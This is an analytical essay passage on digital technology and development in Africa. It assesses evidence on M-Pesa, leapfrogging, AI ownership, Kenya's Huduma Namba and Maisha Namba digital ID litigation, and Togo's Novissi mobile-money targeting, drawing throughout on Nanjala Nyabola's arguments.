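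The best-known estimate of M-Pesa's effect comes from Suri and Jack's *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016). They counted how many M-Pesa agents, the local outlets where people exchange cash for electronic money, had opened within a kilometre of each household between 2008 and 2010, and compared the households' circumstances in 2014. They didn't compare users with non-users because users were richer to begin with, whereas until 2010 new agents seemed to appear without much regard to how well off an area was.

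Each additional agent was associated with 1.2 per cent higher consumption per person, and 3.1 per cent higher in households headed by women. It also lowered the share of households living on less than $1.25 a day by 0.7 percentage points. Suri and Jack multiplied this effect by the average growth in agents and scaled it to the whole country, which gave an estimate of 194,000 households lifted out of extreme poverty, or 2 per cent of all Kenyan households. They also estimated that 185,000 women had moved into business or retail as their main occupation.

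Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), reject this estimate. Their objections vary in strength:

- **Business failure.** Nearly 46 per cent of small Kenyan businesses close within a year, and Suri and Jack do not discuss this. But they measured consumption four years after the agents arrived, so any failures among the surveyed households should already have pulled the average down.
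- **Displacement.** A woman who opens a stall may take customers from her neighbours. This is more serious, because Suri and Jack compared households within the same area. If the neighbours with fewer agents lost income, the gap between the two groups would grow and look like a benefit.
- **Debt.** M-Pesa makes it easy to borrow and to gamble. Borrowed money also raises consumption for a while.
- **Method.** Bateman and colleagues say there was no control group and that agents seek out wealthier areas. The first complaint is overstated, since households with little growth in agents served as the comparison. Suri and Jack also found no link between the spread of agents and earlier consumption.

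Paul Gubbins is more sympathetic to the study in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study*, but he still thinks its conclusions go too far. The study left out the poorest parts of the north and, after 2011, Nairobi. Gubbins also points to a second calculation, of how each household's consumption had changed since 2008, in which the overall effect disappears. Households headed by women did better where agents had multiplied, while those headed by men, if anything, did slightly worse. He suggests that men may have been sending money to women. If so, M-Pesa helped Kenyans share what they had more than it made them richer, though such sharing is still valuable to someone like a single mother whose crop has failed.

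Later experiments support the case for transfers. For *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (2023), Batista and Vicente introduced mobile money to randomly chosen villages in Mozambique. Remittances and household welfare rose, especially after floods, though more people migrated and investment in farming fell. These households' spending rose by 35 per cent in the first year and 24 per cent in the second, according to *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* (2024), a review by J-PAL, the poverty-research network to which Suri belongs. But in remote parts of northern Uganda, new mobile-money agents did not increase use of the service, probably because few people had phones or received remittances.

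Digital credit looks much less promising. J-PAL describes lenders in Malawi who advertised lower late fees than they charged, and 62 per cent of borrowers there failed to repay on time. In Kenya, *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) links saving through mobile banking with a 14-point increase in emergency saving and less hunger. It links app loans with lower emergency savings, though this may be because people already in trouble are the ones who borrow. FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024) reports a default rate of 16.6 per cent on loans of all kinds, up from 10.7 per cent in 2021. FSD Kenya had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it helped fund Suri and Jack's research and Bateman and colleagues call it one of Africa's main advocates of digital finance.

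Outsiders gained too. Vodafone owned 40 per cent of Safaricom, the company that runs M-Pesa, and other investors, most of them foreign, held another 25 per cent. Bateman and colleagues call this arrangement "digital mining". But the Kenyan government owned the remaining 35 per cent. Safaricom paid about KSh75 billion in dividends for the year to March 2019, so the government's share would have been about KSh26 billion and Vodafone's about KSh30 billion. An offshore company called Mobitelea was also an early shareholder. Nobody has formally identified its owners, but Bateman and colleagues report that most analysts suspect members of Kenya's ruling elite.

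M-Pesa supports Nyabola's suspicion that the powerful benefit from innovation, but it also shows that they can do so without making users worse off.

### The case for leapfrogging

*Leapfrogging*, from the African Futures forecasting programme at the Institute for Security Studies, makes a more careful case for technology than treating it as a magic wand. Rich countries have invested in grids, pipes and telephone lines, and every existing system creates interests that resist its replacement. Countries that develop later have fewer such systems to defend. In 2000, Nigeria had about 553,000 landlines for 122 million people. It now has 91 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people. Private companies built much of Africa's mobile network, which left governments free to spend on other things.

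The programme also models a future in which African countries adopt solar power, batteries and broadband faster and build more roads, railways and ports. Africa's economy would be $602 billion larger in 2043 than on its present path, and 81 per cent of Africans would have electricity instead of 73 per cent. Average growth would be 0.24 percentage points a year higher. But the modellers assumed cheaper renewable energy and a smaller informal economy, so the model cannot test whether governments would achieve them. The $602 billion also includes gains from roads and ports, the traditional infrastructure that leapfrogging is supposed to avoid.

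The argument about vested interests is sound but incomplete. Kenya had few landlines, yet the monopoly that ran them still fought the internet for years. The programme itself warns that new technology has often raised profits without raising wages or employment, and that it could deepen inequality. Nyabola's position is therefore close to that of a serious advocate of leapfrogging. Both think that technology can let a country skip a stage and that politics decides who benefits.

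### Does more capable AI change the argument?

In her 2025 interview with The Republic, Nyabola applied the same questions to artificial intelligence. She asked whose labour the industry hides, and said that AI's designers overlook the rural African women who carry water, although its environmental harm burdens them most. She said that someone who has to walk 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water would think about water at the start of designing an AI system, not after the product had become popular.

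The physical impact depends on where the data centres are, since they draw their cooling water locally. Nyabola's point about design applies wherever they are, because few of the people building AI have had to fetch water, and people design around the shortages they know.

Some of the hidden labour is in Nairobi, where moderators sifted the worst of OpenAI's training data for less than two dollars an hour, according to Byaruhanga's *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap*, a commentary on Kenya's 2026 AI bill. He also examines a report that 42.1 per cent of the adult Kenyan internet users surveyed use AI tools, the highest rate in the world. He argues that this figure measures Kenyans' consumption of foreign-owned AI, and that to call it adoption "is to mistake dependence for agency". That conclusion seems too quick, because Kenyans who chose a foreign product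 and turned it to their own purposes, as they did with M-Pesa, were exercising agency even though they did not own it.

Critics of AI in Africa have also based arguments on its weaknesses. Okolo (2025), in *AI is not Africa's savior*, describes a Google-sponsored session at an AI summit in Kigali where a handout called AI "the Only Way to Transform Critical Sectors" in the region. She objects that companies making such claims want to sell to African governments, and that AI systems cannot do what their promoters promise. The second objection is much weaker now that the systems have improved, but the first does not depend on how well they work.

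More capable systems weaken one kind of scepticism. If a nurse in a clinic without a doctor can get a reliable diagnosis from a phone, the patients benefit whoever owns the model, and anyone who would refuse the tool because of its ownership owes them an explanation. But greater capability also strengthens the argument about control, because the more a clinic relies on a system, the more its owner can charge and the more harm they can do by withdrawing it. Better systems might also need fewer human moderators, which would end some badly paid and distressing work but also take away those workers' wages.

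Different companies control different layers of the industry. According to *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which draws on research in Kenya, American companies dominate applications and operating systems, while Chinese companies supply most of the phones and build much of the infrastructure. African operators run telephone and internet services using foreign equipment. Governments respond by training workers in digital skills, but without local ownership this mostly prepares them for lower-paid jobs. Okolo recommends small language models that can run on users' phones. These would reduce dependence on distant data centres, though the phones and their operating systems would still be foreign.

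Kenya had more leverage over M-Pesa's owners than it has over the owners of foreign chatbots. M-Pesa belonged to a company registered in Kenya, the state held more than a third of that company's shares, and the service depended on a licensed local network. Byaruhanga notes that the chatbots Kenyans use earn their money in other jurisdictions. He wants an independent authority with the power to halt an AI system in Kenya, but the current draft of the bill does not create one.

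## What states owe citizens, and which technology helps

In 2021 Nyabola told Soulé and Toulmin, in *COVID-19 and Africa*, that many countries had spent heavily on technology when the money "would have been better spent paying doctors and nurses". She gave no figures, and the claim needs them, because a cheap system that saves nurses hours of paperwork may be worth more than another nurse.

Her Kenyan example does not quite fit the argument, because the children in it had too little technology. The government had promised every child a laptop, but the laptops never came, and when the pandemic closed the schools, children had no way to keep up. The example is more about a broken promise than a choice between gadgets and staff.

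Kenya's digital vaccination record is a better example of the technology Nyabola wants. Every vaccination centre added to a shared database, and people received their records on their phones, which made it easier to travel around the region. Nyabola liked it because it did one simple job, used a device that most Kenyans already relied on for the internet, and did not need expensive infrastructure. She also said that a poor country should not spend more on tracking vaccines than on buying them. By her figure, only 500,000 to 600,000 people had received a vaccine by then, and the record could not fix the vaccine shortage.

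Kenya's online tax system fails the same tests. Nyabola writes in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy* that people could file returns only on a personal computer, which 18.2 per cent of Kenyans surveyed owned. One study found that only six in ten users could navigate the site without help. The site was available only in English and did not work properly with the screen readers blind people use.

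Nyabola told Soulé and Toulmin that girls and young women are the least likely in a family to have a phone, so a service like the phone record, which runs on "devices people already have", may still miss them. A paper copy would solve this for a vaccination record, but the problem is harder to solve when the state moves tax, licences and identity documents online together.

### Huduma Namba

A digital ID is a state identity system that holds personal, often biometric, data in a central database. Kenya began building one in 2019. A new law set up a population register as the "single source of personal information" on citizens and registered foreigners, as the High Court of Kenya recounted in *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020). Each person would get a number called the Huduma Namba ("service number").

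Officials scanned the fingerprints and faces of nearly 40 million people that year, according to local media reports cited by ABC News. The law also allowed them to collect other data, including voice recordings, earlobe shape, DNA and GPS coordinates, though the government said it would not collect DNA or GPS coordinates. The campaigners who sued said the contractor was Idemia, formerly OT-Morpho, which supplied the tablets for the 2017 election.

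Some Kenyans already struggled to get the ordinary identity card. Nubian Kenyans, many of them descended from Sudanese soldiers the British brought to East Africa, must go through a vetting process that most citizens don't. A 2014 law lets officials set up committees to check what an applicant's parents or guardians say. One witness told the court that Nubians in Kibra, in Nairobi, could apply only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, when the committee sat. Somali Kenyans have similar trouble. Nyabola says some people defend this as protecting the government's security, and that it leaves many Somali Kenyans struggling to open bank accounts or get basic services.

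The register did not create these obstacles, but it could make them harder to get around:

1. Members of some groups must pass vetting to get an identity card.
2. An adult must show that card to enter the register.
3. Under the plan as the campaigners understood it, people would need the new number for services such as health care, education and fertiliser subsidies.
4. Anyone who failed the vetting would therefore lose access to all of these, even where a clinic or school might once have accepted other papers.

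An expert witness, Anand Venkatanarayanan, explained that two scans of the same fingerprint never match perfectly, so the system's designers must decide how close a match has to be. If they require a very close match, the system may not recognise someone whose fingerprints have changed with age or manual work, and that person can register twice. If they accept a looser match, the system may wrongly match a new applicant to someone already on the register and reject them.

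Errors in an existing database have already done this kind of damage. Thousands of Kenyan Somalis could not get passports, work or education because official data wrongly listed them as refugees, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). In January 2025 the High Court in Garissa ruled in their favour and gave the government 60 days to remove their names from the refugee databases, JURIST's *Kenya high court affirms citizenship rights of Somali Kenyan nationals* reported. The court also ordered new vetting committees to sort out the cases, so the remedy relies on the kind of body that Nubians complain about.

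### What the courts stopped

The 2020 ruling on Huduma Namba gave the campaigners only part of what they wanted. The judges struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates but allowed the rest, provided the state first enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework. They accepted that people without documents or with poor fingerprints risked exclusion, but did not think this made the system unconstitutional.

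The judges also found no proof of discrimination against Nubians. The new law did not require vetting, and the campaigners had not challenged the 2014 law that did. The evidence was also weak. The main witness on replacing a lost card was a former policeman who had lost his in 1972 and applied for a new one 46 years later. The ruling therefore shows only that the campaigners failed to prove their case against this law, not that Nubians are treated equally. According to the campaigners, two African human rights bodies had already found against Kenya over its treatment of Nubians.

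The government continued with the scheme, announcing soon after the judgment that it had begun the process of issuing numbers and cards. Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System* noted this with concern. In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), Justice Ngaah quashed the launch of the card because the state had not first assessed the risks to people's data, which the new Data Protection Act required. He found that the state had "put the cart before the horse" by collecting the data before it had a law to protect them.

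Its successor, Maisha Namba, combines a personal number, a card with a chip, a digital ID and a master population register. The High Court halted it in December 2023 for the same omission, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. A judge let card printing resume in February 2024, but another judge paused the scheme in July. The court lifted that pause in August while a constitutional challenge continued.

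These halts harmed people who needed identity cards. When printing resumed in February 2024, 600,000 applications for new or replacement cards were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. The state had tied ordinary identity cards to the contested system, so an order that protected people's data also kept some of them without documents. Keeping the old card available during the dispute would have avoided much of this harm.

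The government has since moved quickly, producing more than 1.5 million identity cards between January and May 2026, according to *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records* (Ibrahim, 2026). In October, *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals* (Macdonald, 2026) reported plans to link birth registration to Maisha Namba numbers. This could help children who would otherwise grow up without papers, provided hospitals register every birth, including births to parents without papers.

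But more than half a million ID cards were uncollected in June, according to The Star's *The Puzzle of 520,000 uncollected IDs as state struggles with sensitisation* (2026). Thiong'o warns in *Why 600,000 Kenyans risk being locked out of 2027 elections* that their owners could miss the vote. These people have already got through the application process, including vetting, but still lack cards because the state has become better at printing them than at getting them to people.

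### The state before the citizen

Nyabola thinks such schemes share the fault of putting states before people. After following digital policy talks at the African Union, she told Soulé and Toulmin that policymakers there assume they need to deal only with governments. They discuss cybersecurity and other threats instead of rights and dignity, and do not consult the civil society groups that have worked on these questions for years. She thinks people should come first because they still need protection when states change, and gave the example of South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011.

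She develops the charge in Nyabola (2026), a chapter in *Can African Feminist Philosophy Inform a Holistic Multilateral Approach*. She argues that every system of regulation rests on a philosophy, even if nobody names it. In her view, African governments regulate social media out of concern for the survival of the "Westphalian state", a state with sole authority over its territory. She proposes African feminism as a better basis for international rules and as a way to resolve the contradictions of regulating African social media on Western philosophical foundations.

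The chapter's abstract does not name a rule that would change. Other scholars working on the idea are also more specific about method than about law. The University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025) presents African feminism as a way to question assumptions about progress and value in AI governance, rather than as another identity group's perspective.

The Huduma Namba case suggests what difference it could make to start from the people most likely to lose out, as Nyabola does with AI and the women who carry water. The campaigners asked the court to make the state carry out the earlier rulings on Nubians before it registered anyone. The judges instead treated exclusion as a risk that later regulations could manage. A regulator who took Nyabola's approach would probably have put the rulings first, as the campaigners asked. In regulating social media, the same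 approach might put the harassment of women ahead of insults to officials.

Those are inferences, and a sceptic could reach both results from ordinary human rights law, without any feminist philosophy. Kenya's constitution already protects equality and privacy. The philosophy might add a rule for deciding which takes priority when rights conflict with the state's security or convenience. To show that it does, Nyabola would need a case in which African feminism and human rights law lead to different results.

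### Fifty-two terms in Kiswahili

Nyabola's Kiswahili project, which grew out of the campaign against Huduma Namba, shows more concretely what she means by putting citizens first. Kenya's Data Protection Act has no Kiswahili version and the constitution has no official one, she writes in *Ngugi and Mazrui in Digitalization Policy*, and people cannot organise to defend rights they do not understand.

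The language experts, from Kenya and Tanzania, worked with speakers of Sheng, a Kiswahili-based urban vernacular popular with young Kenyans. The project produced playing cards with the 52 terms and a bilingual manual for teachers and older pupils. Three half-day workshops in Kenya reached 54 teachers. By December 2022, others were working on versions in Somali and isiZulu.

Nobody knows yet whether this has helped anyone defend a right. Participants called the workshops engaging, and some teachers invited the project into their schools, but these responses show only that people were interested. Follow-up workshops to study the method's effectiveness were still being planned when Nyabola wrote. A useful study would check whether pupils who used the cards could later explain what a surveillance law allowed, and whether they or their families complained more often about misused data than others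 did.

Nyabola also argues that powerful people benefit from keeping Kiswahili speakers ignorant of such issues. If so, a vocabulary list can remove only part of the obstacle. After she published an article on data privacy in Taifa Leo, Kenya's main Kiswahili newspaper, the paper stopped replying to her, though she had offered to write for free. She does not know why, so the episode is weak evidence of political pressure.

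Foreign institutions paid for much of this work. Stanford gave a grant in December 2020, and the Canadian High Commission supported the workshops. This is compatible with Nyabola's criticism of donors if that criticism concerns who decides what a community needs. She had encountered the problem in her own work, and East African experts chose the translations, whereas the designers of the Madagascar savings project had not considered their users. The translation project still depended on outside funding, however, and held no workshops in Tanzania because it lacked the money.

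### Can a state regulate itself?

Asking African governments for more digital rules looks like a mistake if they write those rules to protect themselves. In Kenya, for example, a 2025 amendment to the cybercrime law let a government committee order the blocking of websites without going to court, according to allAfrica's *High Court Nullifies Sections of Cybercrimes Law Allowing Website Blocking* (2026). The High Court struck down that power in July 2026, and several campaign groups welcomed the ruling in ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026).

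The best reply, also found in the case, is that one part of a state can restrain another. Nyabola can consistently want more rules that limit officials, such as the duty to assess risks before processing data, and fewer rules that give them new powers.

Such rules still need someone willing to enforce them. In the 2021 Huduma Namba case, an independent group and a judge did so, while Kenya's data protection commissioner, whose office was created to protect citizens, sided with the ministry. She told the court that the campaigners should have complained to her office first, and that the Act did not apply to data the state had collected before it came into force. The judge allowed the challenge because one applicant, the Katiba Institute, was a public-interest group rather than a person whose data the state held, so it could not have used the complaints procedure.

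However, courts are slow, and Kenya had already scanned tens of millions of people by the time of the first ruling. Junck (2026) writes in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* that courts across Africa often lack the money or independence to provide a remedy, and that 30 of 40 African countries assessed in 2024 lacked robust safeguards for AI.

Kenya has promised something closer to the consultation Nyabola asks for. In its 2023–2027 plan, described in the Open Government Partnership's *Safe and Responsible Digital Transformation*, the government admits that online services could deepen historical inequalities. It commits to a forum in which academics, companies and civil society would together hold as many seats as public bodies. The partnership's reviewers rated the plan's potential as "substantial" but have not yet judged whether Kenya carried it out. Much will depend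 on whether the forum can delay a launch, since a ministry can consult critics and then ignore them.

### Can technology build state capacity?

Nyabola's critics can fairly answer that some states are weak partly because they lack information. A government cannot send money to poor people if it does not know who they are, however honest its officials are. Kenya's 2022 election results website helped a weak electoral commission publish a credible count, and Togo is a stronger example.

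In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, a programme of emergency payments by mobile money. The country had no register of poor households. Aiken, Bellue, Karlan and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how the programme chose recipients when it expanded into rural areas with funding from the charity GiveDirectly:

1. Researchers used satellite images and survey data to find the 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts.
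2. They telephoned thousands of people and asked about their living conditions.
3. They trained a model to recognise the patterns of phone use that went with poverty.
4. They applied the model to phone subscribers in those cantons, and the programme paid the people whom it predicted to be poorest.

The researchers compared the methods by how many poor people each wrongly left out. The phone model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the geographic methods that the government was considering, but 9 to 35 per cent more than the researchers estimated for methods that rely on a complete social registry. Togo could not have built such a registry in the middle of a pandemic, so the model was an improvement on what was available, though not a good reason to do without a registry permanently.

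*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by the same researchers, tested what the payments achieved. They compared people randomly chosen to receive money with others who had to wait. In surveys, recipients reported better food security and mental health, but the researchers could not detect these gains from phone data alone. Phone records helped the state decide whom to pay, but it still needed surveys to find out whether the payments had worked.

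Novissi therefore gave Togo an ability it had lacked, but outside researchers built the model and a foreign charity funded the rural payments. Any lasting gain in state capacity depends on whether Togolese officials can run and correct such a system themselves. Public trust also matters, because call records show whom people know and where they go. Nyabola warned about this in 2021, when Singapore gave its police contact-tracing data it had promised to keep private.

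The results date from 2022, and a newer model could probably rank subscribers more accurately, but it would not help people who are excluded before anyone runs the model. Applicants to Novissi needed a voter card and a phone number, so a Togolese farmer without a voter card was in much the same position as a Nubian Kenyan without an identity card.
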